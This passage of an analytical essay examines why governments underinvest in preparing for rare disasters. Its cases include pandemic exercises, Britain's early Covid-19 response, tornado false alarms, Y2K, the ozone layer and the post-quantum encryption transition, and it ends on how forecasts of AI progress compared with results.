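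These results are compatible with the county data. Survey respondents learn what each candidate did about prevention, whereas most voters never find out, because a new flood barrier is rarely news. Lack of information therefore seems a better explanation than hostility to prevention. It is also more hopeful, since politicians could publicise their preparations. But they would still have to persuade voters that a stockpile will be useful, and nobody can demonstrate that until a disaster happens.

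### Warnings and exercises before 2020

In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a panel that the World Health Organization and the World Bank had set up, published *A World at Risk*. It warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy. The board complained of a "cycle of panic and neglect", in which governments spend heavily during an outbreak and lose interest once the danger passes. The board set several deadlines for September 2020, and by the end of that month Covid-19 had killed a million people.

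The board's warning came too late to make much difference. Britain and the United States had earlier and more specific warnings from their own exercises.

In October 2016 British officials spent three days rehearsing a severe flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. Peters's *Lloyd*, a news report for people in local government, says the exercise's final report found Britain's preparedness "not currently sufficient" for the extreme demands of such a pandemic. Central government kept the lessons secret from local councils, which would have had to carry out much of the response. Cygnus produced 22 recommendations, and the Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?* reports that eight were still incomplete in Scotland when Covid-19 arrived, including those to fit protective masks properly and expand social care.

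One reason was Brexit. In 2018 and 2019 officials were planning for shortages of food, fuel and medicine in case Britain left the European Union without a deal, and this took priority over the Cygnus recommendations, according to The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans*. The choice was more reasonable than it looks now, because a no-deal exit had a date and a substantial probability, while a pandemic had neither. Some ministers also told the inquiry that the no-deal planning had made the country better at handling emergencies.

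Cygnus was seriously flawed because it rehearsed a flu that had already spread everywhere. Britain's 2011 national plan likewise assumed that the country would cope with a pandemic's consequences rather than try to stop it spreading. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports that Sally Davies, a former chief medical officer, regretted the reliance on flu. Alice, a smaller exercise in February 2016, had dealt with a coronavirus. Its participants asked for a plan comparing quarantine with self-isolation, but officials had not produced an adequate one by 2020.

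The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, ran from January to August 2019 and involved 19 federal agencies and 12 states. In the scenario, travellers brought a new flu from China, 110 million Americans fell ill and 586,000 died. Participants found that federal agencies disagreed about who was in charge, that states couldn't easily get supplies, and that American factories couldn't make enough protective equipment. Officials drafted a report in October and marked it not for public release. *The New York Times* revealed it in March 2020, when hospitals were running short of masks.

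Both governments paid for the exercises but did not fix all the problems they revealed. One department can fund an exercise from its own budget, while extra social care or a domestic mask industry costs far more and needs the agreement of several departments. Secrecy made the problems easier to neglect because opponents and journalists could not ask about recommendations they had never seen. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has recommended that British governments publish their findings within three months of each exercise and an action plan within six.

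### Britain from January to March 2020

| Week beginning | News of the virus | What the British government did |
|---|---|---|
| 30 December | China reports unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan | Health officials begin to monitor it |
| 6 January | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genome | Scientists start work on a test |
| 13 January | Thailand finds the first case outside China | A specialist advisory group meets |
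| 20 January | China confirms spread between people and locks down Wuhan | The health secretary chairs the emergency committee, COBRA |
| 27 January | The WHO declares an international emergency | Britain confirms its first two cases and flies citizens home from Wuhan |
| 3 February | Deaths in China pass the worldwide total for SARS | The prime minister warns in a speech that panic could harm trade |
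| 10 February | Infections rise on a cruise ship off Japan | Officials rehearse an outbreak in Exercise Nimbus |
| 17 February | Italy closes off 11 towns | Neither the cabinet nor COBRA meets during the school holiday |
| 24 February | Doctors find the first infection caught inside Britain | Travellers from northern Italy receive advice to isolate |
| 2 March | Britain has its first death | The prime minister chairs COBRA for the first time |
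| 9 March | Italy locks down and the WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic | People with symptoms receive advice to stay at home |
| 16 March | Scientists publish a forecast that hospitals will be overwhelmed | The government advises everyone to avoid contact, then closes schools and pubs |
| 23 March | Many European countries are already in lockdown | The prime minister announces a lockdown |

Some scientists understood the danger very early. Jeremy Farrar, who ran the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, emailed senior colleagues about the outbreak on 3 January, according to an account published as evidence by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). In January the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse calculated that half the population could catch the virus in about a year, which would at least double the national death rate and overwhelm the health service, according to a summary of his inquiry evidence by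 NHS Providers, which represents English hospitals. Farrar and the modeller Neil Ferguson agreed with the calculation and said they had discussed it with the government's two most senior scientific advisers.

The warning was weaker by the time it reached ministers. Woolhouse told the inquiry that the minutes of SAGE, the main scientific advisory group, did not convey how serious and urgent the situation was, although he knew that members such as Farrar were deeply worried.

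Other evidence was reassuring. SARS had killed only 774 people, bird flu had stopped after about 100 cases in Vietnam, and the swine flu of 2009 had been mild. In January the chief scientific adviser told COBRA that there was limited evidence of infection from people without symptoms. If such infection had been rare, isolating the sick might have contained the virus, as it did with SARS.

By February this reassurance was becoming less convincing. The governments in London, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland all knew of a worst-case scenario in which up to 80% of people would catch the virus. In *Statement from the Chair*, published in November 2025, Baroness Hallett, who chairs the inquiry, called February 2020 "a lost month". The Doctor, a British Medical Association magazine, quotes the inquiry's finding that Boris Johnson, the prime minister, was slow because of "his optimism that it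 would amount to nothing" and because he had other priorities.

A rough calculation shows that a less optimistic government could have justified spending early on tests and protective equipment. If 80% of the population caught the virus and 1% of them died, about 540,000 people would die. If officials in mid-February gave this scenario only a 10% chance, the expected number of deaths would be 54,000. If spending £1 billion prevented 5% of them, it would save 2,700 lives on average, at about £370,000 each. At the time, the government was willing to spend around £2 million to prevent a death on the roads. Covid-19 mostly killed older people, who lost fewer years of life, but the spending would still have been reasonable. A lockdown in mid-February would have been much harder to justify.

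On 11 March, Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, thought that 5,000 to 10,000 Londoners had the virus, according to another NHS Providers summary. Two days later it was clear that the true number of cases was several times higher than officials had estimated. According to the BBC, the inquiry found that Whitty was reluctant for Britain to give up on containment before any other country had, and preferred to wait for the WHO. Advisers in this crisis may also have feared being the only ones to get it wrong.

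### Failure to prepare and failure to act

In March 2020 Britain could run only a few thousand tests a day, so nobody could see how far the virus had spread. This was mostly a failure to prepare. Scientists had created a test within days, as Matt Hancock, then the health secretary, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (*Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 30 November 2023*, 2023), but Britain had no plan for using it on a large scale. Hancock said the government did have pandemic plans but accepted that they were inadequate.

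Bad preparation also made ministers slower to act. They relied on the health department's assurances that Britain was ready, so in January they saw less reason to hurry than if they had known how weak the country's defences were.

But ministers could have acted on the warning in February with what they already had. They could have held cabinet meetings, ordered more tests, and asked officials to plan for a lockdown and for ending one. None of the four governments had such a plan when the lockdown began.

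The failures are easier to tell apart in the autumn of 2020, when Britain had far more tests, better data and months of experience. Scientists had predicted a second wave from early in the pandemic. The British government still imposed weak restrictions in England and rejected a short lockdown in late September, then ordered a longer one on 5 November. Scotland brought in strict local measures quickly and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. Missing equipment can't explain England's delay. But ministers had a clearer idea by then of how much restrictions cost, and many of their own party's MPs opposed new ones.

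Delay was harmful because infections were doubling about every three days in March, a fivefold increase in a week. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* estimates that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July, or 48% of the total. People had already begun to avoid one another before the lockdown on 23 March, which partly explains why the proportion is not higher. The estimate comes from a model, so it depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved.

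Hallett also concluded that if the milder restrictions of 16 March had started sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary. This is more speculative than the estimate of deaths, but it matters more for the politics of prevention. If it is right, acting earlier would have reduced the burden of the response as well as the number of deaths, and a government that waits to avoid unpopular measures may have to impose harsher ones.

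### The case that governments did too much

Critics of lockdowns argue that the worst mistake of 2020 was an overreaction. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 3 October 2023* (2023) records counsel to the inquiry listing some of the harms as the hearings opened. National output fell by 10% in 2020, children lost education, mental illness rose, and doctors missed or delayed treating other diseases. In October 2020 the epidemiologists Sunetra Gupta, Jay Bhattacharya and Martin Kulldorff published the Great Barrington Declaration, which proposed protecting the old and frail while everyone else lived normally.

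Some evidence supports part of the critics' case. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson compared neighbouring American counties with different rules and found that visits to businesses fell by 60%, but legal restrictions accounted for only 7 percentage points of that fall. People mostly stayed away by choice, so compulsory orders may have added less protection than their supporters believed. The result also means that critics overestimated the economic damage the orders caused.

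Sweden never had a general lockdown, though it restricted large gatherings and visits to care homes. Its excess deaths over 2020 to 2022 were among the lowest in Europe, but in the first wave it had about ten times as many deaths per head as Norway. Swedes also trusted public advice more than people in many other countries did. Sweden's experience shows that a country could do reasonably well without a lockdown, but not that Britain could have done so in late March, when its hospitals were filling up.

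The inquiry rejected the claim that the March lockdown was wrong, because by then ministers had clear advice that not locking down would lead to an unacceptable loss of life. This judgement covers only the choice that remained on 23 March, not whether every later measure did more good than harm. Long school closures are the hardest to defend, since children were at little risk themselves. Woolhouse, who had given one of the earliest warnings, later wrote a book arguing that Britain could have avoided lockdown by acting sooner and protecting vulnerable people better. Britain can have underreacted in February and still overreacted later in the year, and the underreaction probably made the overreaction more likely.

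### Does recent harm make prevention pay?

South Korea and Taiwan had both had outbreaks of dangerous coronaviruses before Covid-19. In 2015 a traveller brought Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) to South Korea, where 186 people caught it and 38 died. President Park Geun-hye's approval rating fell to 29%. The country then changed its laws so that regulators could approve new tests quickly in an emergency and health officials could trace contacts with phone and bank card records. On 27 January 2020, when South Korea had four known cases of Covid-19, officials asked companies to develop tests, and they approved the first one eight days later.

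After SARS in 2003, Taiwan set up a central command for epidemics, strengthened its disease control law and stockpiled masks. Its inspectors began boarding flights from Wuhan on 31 December 2019. By the end of 2020 Covid-19 had killed 7 people in Taiwan and about 900 in South Korea, compared with more than 70,000 in Britain.

Recent harm helped by giving officials experience and politicians a reason to fear being unprepared. In April 2020 South Korea's governing party won a landslide, and many observers credited its handling of the virus. But Taiwan also had other reasons to be vigilant, since it distrusted information from China and was outside the WHO. New Zealand kept deaths very low in 2020 without any comparable experience, helped by its isolation and a strict early lockdown.

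Suffering through a deadly outbreak isn't enough to keep a government prepared for the next one. After SARS killed 44 people in Canada, most of them around Toronto, the province of Ontario bought some 55 million protective masks. By 2017 most of its emergency supplies had expired. Similarly, the United States never fully replaced the tens of millions of masks it used from its national stockpile during the 2009 swine flu pandemic.

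Healy and Malhotra found that public concern faded in the same way. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30% of residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities. By mid-2008, only 2% called flood protection the top concern. The surveys asked slightly different questions, and part of the decline was reasonable because engineers had repaired some of the defences in the meantime. Across US counties, ordinary disaster damage did not lead to more spending on preparedness. Only exceptional disasters seem to have that effect, as Katrina did even in California, where 64% of voters soon approved $4.1 billion for flood control.

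Politicians therefore have a few years after a disaster when prevention is popular, and the effect lasts longer if they use that time to make changes that don't depend on annual budgets. South Korea's emergency powers stayed in law at little cost, whereas Ontario had to keep paying to replace its masks. Learning from the last outbreak is also risky, because the next may be different. Taiwan had border controls that suited a virus like SARS, but it was slow to vaccinate, and most of its Covid-19 deaths came in 2022.

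### Why rankings of preparedness misled

In October 2019 researchers at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Johns Hopkins University and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries. The United States came first overall and Britain second, and Britain scored highest for responding rapidly to an epidemic.

In 2022 Thomas Bollyky and colleagues studied 177 countries and found no meaningful link between pandemic preparedness scores and Covid-19 infection rates. Countries where people trusted their government and one another had fewer infections. Trust plausibly matters because tracing and isolation depend on people's cooperation, though it may be partly a result of good government and not a separate cause.

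The index mostly counted laboratories, plans, laws and trained staff. It could not measure whether a prime minister would attend meetings or whether a plan would suit the next disease. The results of Exercise Cygnus would have made Britain look less prepared, but they were secret.

The scores also looked like worse predictors than they were because rich countries have older populations and count their deaths more carefully. In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for age and used estimates of excess deaths, which include deaths that doctors never recorded as Covid-19. After these adjustments, countries with higher scores tended to do better, though the United States still did much worse than its score suggested. So preparedness probably does help on average, but it was a mistake to treat a high score as a reason to relax.

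### Preparation since the pandemic

Governments have a mixed record of spending on pandemic prevention since Covid-19. If recent harm makes prevention more rewarding for governments, they should now be spending freely, because Covid-19 was a far greater shock than MERS or SARS.

In May 2025 the WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. They left the hardest part, how to share viruses and the products companies make from them, to an annex. Under the agreement, drug companies that join the sharing system would offer the WHO 20% of their vaccines, tests and treatments during a pandemic, at least half of that for free. Countries can't ratify the agreement until they have adopted the annex, which they aimed to finish by May 2026 but still haven't.

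A country that reports a new virus helps everyone else and may suffer for it. When South African scientists announced the Omicron variant in November 2021, other governments banned flights from the region within days. Poorer countries want a guaranteed share of vaccines in return for sharing virus samples, but countries with large drug industries worry that strict terms would discourage research. Each government also answers to its own voters, who would notice if vaccines went abroad during a shortage.

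The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has kept pandemic preparation in the news in Britain, and in July 2026 it published a report on the buying of medical equipment. In March 2026 the government responded to the 19 recommendations in the inquiry's second report and promised to track its progress on a public dashboard, which would make the kind of quiet neglect that followed Cygnus harder. The government also ran a much larger exercise, Pegasus, in the autumn of 2025, and has committed £1 billion to a new biosecurity centre. But inquiries also keep attention on the last disease, and it will become clear how well the dashboard works only when ministers need the money for something else.

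The United States has moved the other way. It left the WHO in January 2026, and the WHO cut its two-year budget by about a fifth as it lost American funding. In 2025 the American government cancelled more than $700 million of support for Moderna's work on vaccines against bird flu and other pandemic flu strains. Officials said they doubted that the technology was safe and effective, but many vaccine scientists disagreed.

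Bird flu is the clearest current test of whether governments will pay for a warning system. The H5N1 strain reached American dairy cattle by March 2024. By July 2025 it had infected more than 1,000 herds and 70 people, one of whom had died. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention then ended its emergency response because it had found no new human cases since February. That was defensible if infections had fallen, but some experts suspected that fewer farm workers were coming forward for tests. Britain bought 5 million doses of a vaccine against this type of flu in December 2024. If no pandemic follows, the doses will expire unused, which is what should happen in most years.

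## False alarms, heeded warnings and when waiting is right

A government can afford to let some flu vaccine expire, but it hears about many other dangers, and most come to nothing. An official who rejects every warning will nearly always be right and will save a lot of money. Waiting can also bring better evidence, and hasty programmes sometimes do harm. An institution that holds back may therefore be acting sensibly, even if one of the warnings later comes true.

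### Missed events and false alarms

An institution has to decide how strong a warning must be before it acts. If it acts on weaker warnings, it will respond to more real events but start more programmes against events that never happen. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 warnings, 20 of which are real, and can rate how strong each one is. Acting on a warning costs 1 unit and, if the warning is real, prevents all of the harm.

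| Threshold | Real events caught | False alarms | Total cost if a missed event costs 10 | If it costs 30 | If it costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8 | 7 | 135 | 375 | 1,215 |
| Medium | 15 | 85 | 150 | 250 | 600 |
| Low | 19 | 381 | 410 | 430 | 500 |

If a missed event costs 10, the agency should act only on the strongest warnings, even though it will miss 12 of the 20 real events. If a missed event costs 100, it should use the low threshold, even though 95% of its programmes will turn out to be unnecessary. An agency can therefore choose the right threshold and still miss a disaster or respond to a long run of false alarms.

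Better evidence can reduce misses without adding false alarms. In the 1990s the US National Weather Service installed Doppler radar, which detects rotating winds inside a storm. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that the share of tornadoes with a warning rose from 35% to 60%, while the share of warnings that were false alarms fell slightly. Expected deaths in a tornado were 45% lower after the installation.

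### The value of waiting

Suppose a threat has a 30% chance of being real and would cause a loss of 100. A programme costing 20 would prevent the whole loss, but nobody can get the 20 back. Acting now is worth 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10 on average, so it passes the cost rule.

Now suppose a study will show within a year whether the threat is real, and the programme would still work then. A government that waits will pay the 20 only if the threat is real. Waiting is worth 0.3 × (100 − 20), or 24, which is 14 more than acting now, so the government should wait. Economists call this difference an option value.

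Acting now can be better than waiting if the chance to act might pass before the study is finished. If the probability of that is q, waiting is worth 24 × (1 − q), which is less than the value of acting now, 10, when q is above about 58%. This threshold is lower when the threat is more likely to be real. If the threat has a 60% chance of being real, acting now is worth 40 and waiting is worth 48 × (1 − q), so the government should act now if q is above about 17%.

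Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published an early version of this argument in 1974. They considered projects that would permanently destroy a natural area, so the option value favoured protecting it. Government spending and disasters can both be irreversible, but people who cite the value of waiting often consider only the spending.

Governments can often take a step between acting fully and waiting. If spending 3 guarantees that the programme will still be possible when the study is finished, that option is worth 21, about twice as much as acting now. Governments also need less evidence to justify precautions they can undo. If a government could recover the 20 after a reassuring result, acting now would be worth 24, with no risk of acting too late.

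The case for waiting depends on new information coming. An official who wants to wait should be able to say which study will settle the matter and what result would lead to action.

### What false alarms do to trust

A false alarm may also make people less likely to respond to the next warning. Tornado warnings in the United States are useful for studying this because there are thousands of them, and about three in four are false alarms.

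In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter compared deaths and injuries in tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 across areas with different false alarm rates, adjusting for other influences such as tornado strength. Where the false alarm rate was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between areas), expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher.

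Survey results are less consistent. In one survey, people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves, but the actual rate did not predict how many false alarms people thought there had been. People seem unlikely to lose trust because of false alarms they hadn't noticed. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that a county's false alarm rate did not predict whether they took shelter. People who believed that false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter.

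Casualty figures are better evidence than what people say in interviews, although areas with many false alarms may be more dangerous in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The effect is probably real, but that doesn't mean forecasters should issue far fewer warnings, since people without a warning may not shelter at all.

Forecasters may be able to keep people's trust by giving the odds, because someone who hears "a 30% chance" has less reason to feel misled when nothing happens. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) asked people to decide, night after night, whether to salt a town's roads against ice. People followed the advice they were given less when it had produced many false alarms. Cutting the number of false alarms a little made no clear difference, but adding the probability of freezing improved their decisions.

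### The swine flu programme of 1976

In early 1976 a new flu virus infected about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. It resembled the virus that scientists then blamed for the pandemic of 1918. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American, and Congress provided $135 million.

The virus never spread beyond the base. More than 40 million people received the vaccine between October and December, and it caused Guillain–Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is sometimes fatal, in about one in 100,000 of them. The government stopped the programme on 16 December. The head of the Centers for Disease Control, who had championed it, soon lost his job.

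Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg investigated the decision for the next administration and published their findings in 1978. They reported that experts privately put the chance of a pandemic at 2% to 20%, but nobody had asked them for a number. Even a 2% chance could have justified making the vaccine. The flu pandemic of 1957 had killed roughly 70,000 Americans. If a vaccine could prevent half that many deaths, then at a 2% chance of a pandemic it would save 700 lives on average, at about $190,000 per life saved.

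The government's worst mistake was to decide in March both to make the vaccine and to give it to everyone. It could have stored the vaccine and watched for more cases, as some experts suggested. Their opponents replied that flu can cross the country faster than doctors can vaccinate people, which was a fair point in March but a weaker one each month that no new cases appeared. By October the southern hemisphere had been through its winter without an outbreak, so the danger was clearly much smaller than it had seemed, but officials had never agreed what evidence would make them stop.

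### The Year 2000 computer fault

To save memory, early programmers stored years as two digits, so many computers would treat the year 2000 as 1900. A bank's computer might calculate a century of interest, or a factory's might reject new supplies as expired. A few programmers pointed out the problem in the 1970s, but most organisations ignored it until the mid-1990s. The US Commerce Department later estimated that Americans spent about $100 billion on repairs.

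Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The American military lost data from some spy satellites for a few days. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results about the risk of Down's syndrome.

Institutions acted on the warning about the year 2000 computer bug partly because it came with an exact date. The date was certain to arrive, and waiting beyond it would bring no benefit. The remedy was dull but familiar. Programmers could rewrite the dates and then test a system by setting its clock forward, and most organisations could afford the work. Each organisation was also responsible for its own computers, and lawyers, auditors and insurers were asking directors what they had done. In the United States, a presidential council under John Koskinen monitored progress from 1998.

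People soon began to ask whether the danger had been real. This is an example of the preparedness paradox, in which successful preparation limits the damage and people conclude that they never needed to prepare. But a false alarm would also have led to a quiet New Year, so the lack of damage can't settle the question by itself.

The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the Y2K spending was wasted. Italy and several other countries had done far less than the United States or Britain and had few serious failures. The same was true of many small businesses. Quiggin thought that many organisations should have waited to see what broke and then repaired it. Defenders of the spending, such as the British software engineer Martyn Thomas, point to the many faults that programmers found and corrected beforehand. Some had already caused trouble. For example, shops' tills had rejected credit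 cards that expired in 2000.

Quiggin's comparison is good evidence against the most frightening predictions, that power stations and water supplies would fail everywhere. It is less informative about large banks, because countries that started late depended less on old custom-built software and could use products that American companies had already corrected. Most likely, repairs to payment systems and other critical computers were necessary, but much of the checking of minor equipment was not. A bank that loses track of its customers' money may not recover, but if an office printer fails, someone can fix it the next morning, so waiting does little harm and shows exactly what needs repair.

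### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a free oxygen atom, and can then react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

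The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but the case for further restrictions later seemed to weaken. The National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss of ozone at about 7% in 1976, about 16% in 1979 and only 2% to 4% in 1984. By then, a government that had waited for better science would have thought it was right to wait.

In May 1985 the British scientists Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40% since the 1970s. No model had predicted this. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Nobody had yet proved that CFCs caused the hole. But the gases stay in the air for decades, so the extra damage from waiting for proof would have lasted for most of a lifetime.

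The ozone hole gave politicians evidence to show voters, though negotiations had begun before anyone had heard of it. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments knew whom to regulate. The largest, DuPont, earned only about 2% of its revenue from CFCs and expected to sell the substitutes. American officials calculated that the benefits of preventing skin cancers would far exceed the cost of the controls. Poorer countries had extra time to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help them pay.

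The preparedness paradox is less of a problem here because scientists can measure chlorine and ozone separately. Chlorine in the stratosphere began to fall after the controls took effect, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA simulated a world without the controls and found that it would have lost two-thirds of its ozone by 2065.

AI Impacts has listed features that may be rare among successful efforts to reduce a risk, such as a novel danger, little concern among leading scientists and no feedback until the end. Neither case had many of these features. Engineers could test their repairs before the deadline, and governments tightened the Montreal Protocol several times as new measurements came in.

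Drawing rules from two successes is risky because failures may have had the same advantages. TEPCO, for example, knew how to make rooms watertight, could afford to do it and was clearly responsible for its own plant, but it had neither a date for a tsunami nor a visible sign of damage. One case can't prove that this explains its failure to act, but it suggests that a known remedy and a responsible owner are not enough.

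### Replacing the internet's encryption

Institutions now face a similar warning about encryption. Public-key cryptography lets two computers agree on a secret over an open line. The most common types, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers were thought unable to solve in a practical amount of time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve them.

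Nobody had built a quantum computer that could break widely used encryption by August 2024, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued three standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should resist such a machine. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024) warned that moving from a new standard to full use can take 10 to 20 years, and that spies can copy encrypted messages now and read them once they have the technology.

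The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple rule for when this matters. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the number of years that the change will take, and z the number of years until someone can break the old encryption. An organisation is already late if

x + y > z

A hospital that must protect records for 15 years and needs 8 years to change its systems is already late if its encryption can be broken within 23 years. It will lose the chance to protect some of those records long before it can learn when the break will come, so waiting for certainty makes little sense.

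Governments and companies set deadlines years ahead for moving to quantum-resistant encryption, and had begun to shorten them before December 2026. In June, President Trump signed one order on this move and another directing a national effort to build a useful quantum computer (Kelley, 2026, *Executive orders seek to hasten quantum computing—and guard against its use*). The first order moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, and Google had chosen 2029 for its own systems (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). On 27 October, NIST published its final timetable, which would disallow the old algorithms after 2035, with federal milestones in 2030 and 2031 (EconoTimes, 2026, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*).

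Most organisations had barely started moving to post-quantum encryption. Haque, Vinberg and colleagues (2026) tested 10,000 internet addresses for each of seven protocols in *Empirical Assessment of Post-Quantum Cryptography Adoption Status in TLS*, and found that 11% of organisations supported post-quantum encryption for secure web pages and under 5% for email and most other uses. *Measurement Study of Post-Quantum Readiness of Internet* (2026) found no post-quantum signatures in the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The standards already exist, and the study attributes the delay mainly to cost, operational difficulties and old equipment.

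On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US bodies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but called for quick upgrades. Eight large technology companies backed them in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). The next day NIST (2026) told organisations to aggressively speed up their plans. It also promised a faster timetable, five weeks after publishing the last one, as Soghoian (2026) noted in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*.

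On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) said that each had found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. Both had planned to finish changing their own systems several years from now, but will instead finish in the first half of 2027.

The years of preparation had already produced a replacement. NIST had designed its new standards to resist quantum computers, but partly by luck they also avoid the weaknesses that the AI models found, because they use different mathematics. On 30 November Anthropic had published separate research that slightly weakens the mathematics behind two of the new standards. It is not a practical attack, and NIST remains confident in the standards, but it is a reason to build systems whose encryption is easy to replace again.

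Moving too fast is also dangerous. Soghoian fears that an upgrade on the scale of the Year 2000 work, but without the years of planning and testing, could knock important systems offline. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts urged calm but advised businesses to move quickly. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommended a measured approach for most users.

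Neither the agencies nor the companies have named the affected algorithms, so outsiders can't judge the danger well, but they can still decide what to do first. Under Mosca's rule, the most urgent systems are those that hold long-lasting secrets or take years to replace. A small shop whose software supplier will send it an update can reasonably wait.

### How often sharp breaks happen

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often forecasts of sharp technological breaks come true. Forecasters seldom state exactly what would count as a break, and people remember the striking successes and failures better than the rest. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes an early forecast of this kind. The historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling and extended the pattern to human thought. In 1909 he predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity"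 by 2025.

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright (2002) asked a panel to judge the list, and fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time. In computers and communications, where progress followed steady trends, about 80% had. These forecasts covered ordinary technological change, and sharp breaks ought to be harder to predict.

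More is known about how often the breaks themselves occur. In a survey completed in 2020, AI Impacts examined 38 historical trends, such as the length of bridges and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Ten events produced a clear jump of more than 100 years in at least one trend. They included the transatlantic telegraph, the first nuclear weapons and a 1987 discovery about superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance. About a third of the trends contained such a jump, and about half contained a jump of some kind.

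These proportions are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Many of the trends also covered centuries, and large jumps occurred only about once every thousand years per trend, or a 1% chance per decade. The rate may be higher when research is moving quickly.

Someone who hears that a particular technology is about to leap ahead can reasonably start by giving the claim a 1% chance of being true, which justifies a good deal of doubt. Strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 20, would raise that probability to about 17%, which is enough to justify many cheap precautions.

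## How forecasts of rapid AI progress have been received

Forecasts of advanced AI predict an unusually large change, in which AI systems match or exceed people across most intellectual work, including AI research. Some researchers and company heads expect this within a few years, and many of them warn that it could end in catastrophe. Institutions might underreact because they don't believe these forecasts, or they might believe them and still do little.

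### Forecasts made in 2022

In the summer and autumn of 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, disease or the climate. Others were superforecasters, people whose forecasts in earlier tournaments had been unusually accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the participants' forecasts with what happened. They had forecast, among other things, the year in which an AI would first reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

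| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI reached olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

One surprise is weak evidence, since an event with a probability of 8.6% should happen about one time in twelve. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, but they probably share a cause, because language models improved faster than expected at nearly everything.

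The experts gave the olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. On this evidence alone, someone who had trusted both groups equally should then have been about 79% confident in the experts. But across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were far too optimistic about climate technology. For example, the experts expected machines to remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the true figure was about 10,000.

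The superforecasters seem to have assumed that technology changes slowly, which is usually true. Individual forecasters of both kinds were no more accurate than a simple formula that assumed no change.

The tournament also asked how likely AI was to kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median superforecaster said about 2.1%, and the median AI expert said 12%. Accuracy on the short-run questions barely correlated with views on such risks, so the olympiad result doesn't show which group is right about them.

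### Forecasts made for 2025

People who followed AI closely made much more accurate forecasts over a shorter period. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed a survey in which 421 volunteers forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
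| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
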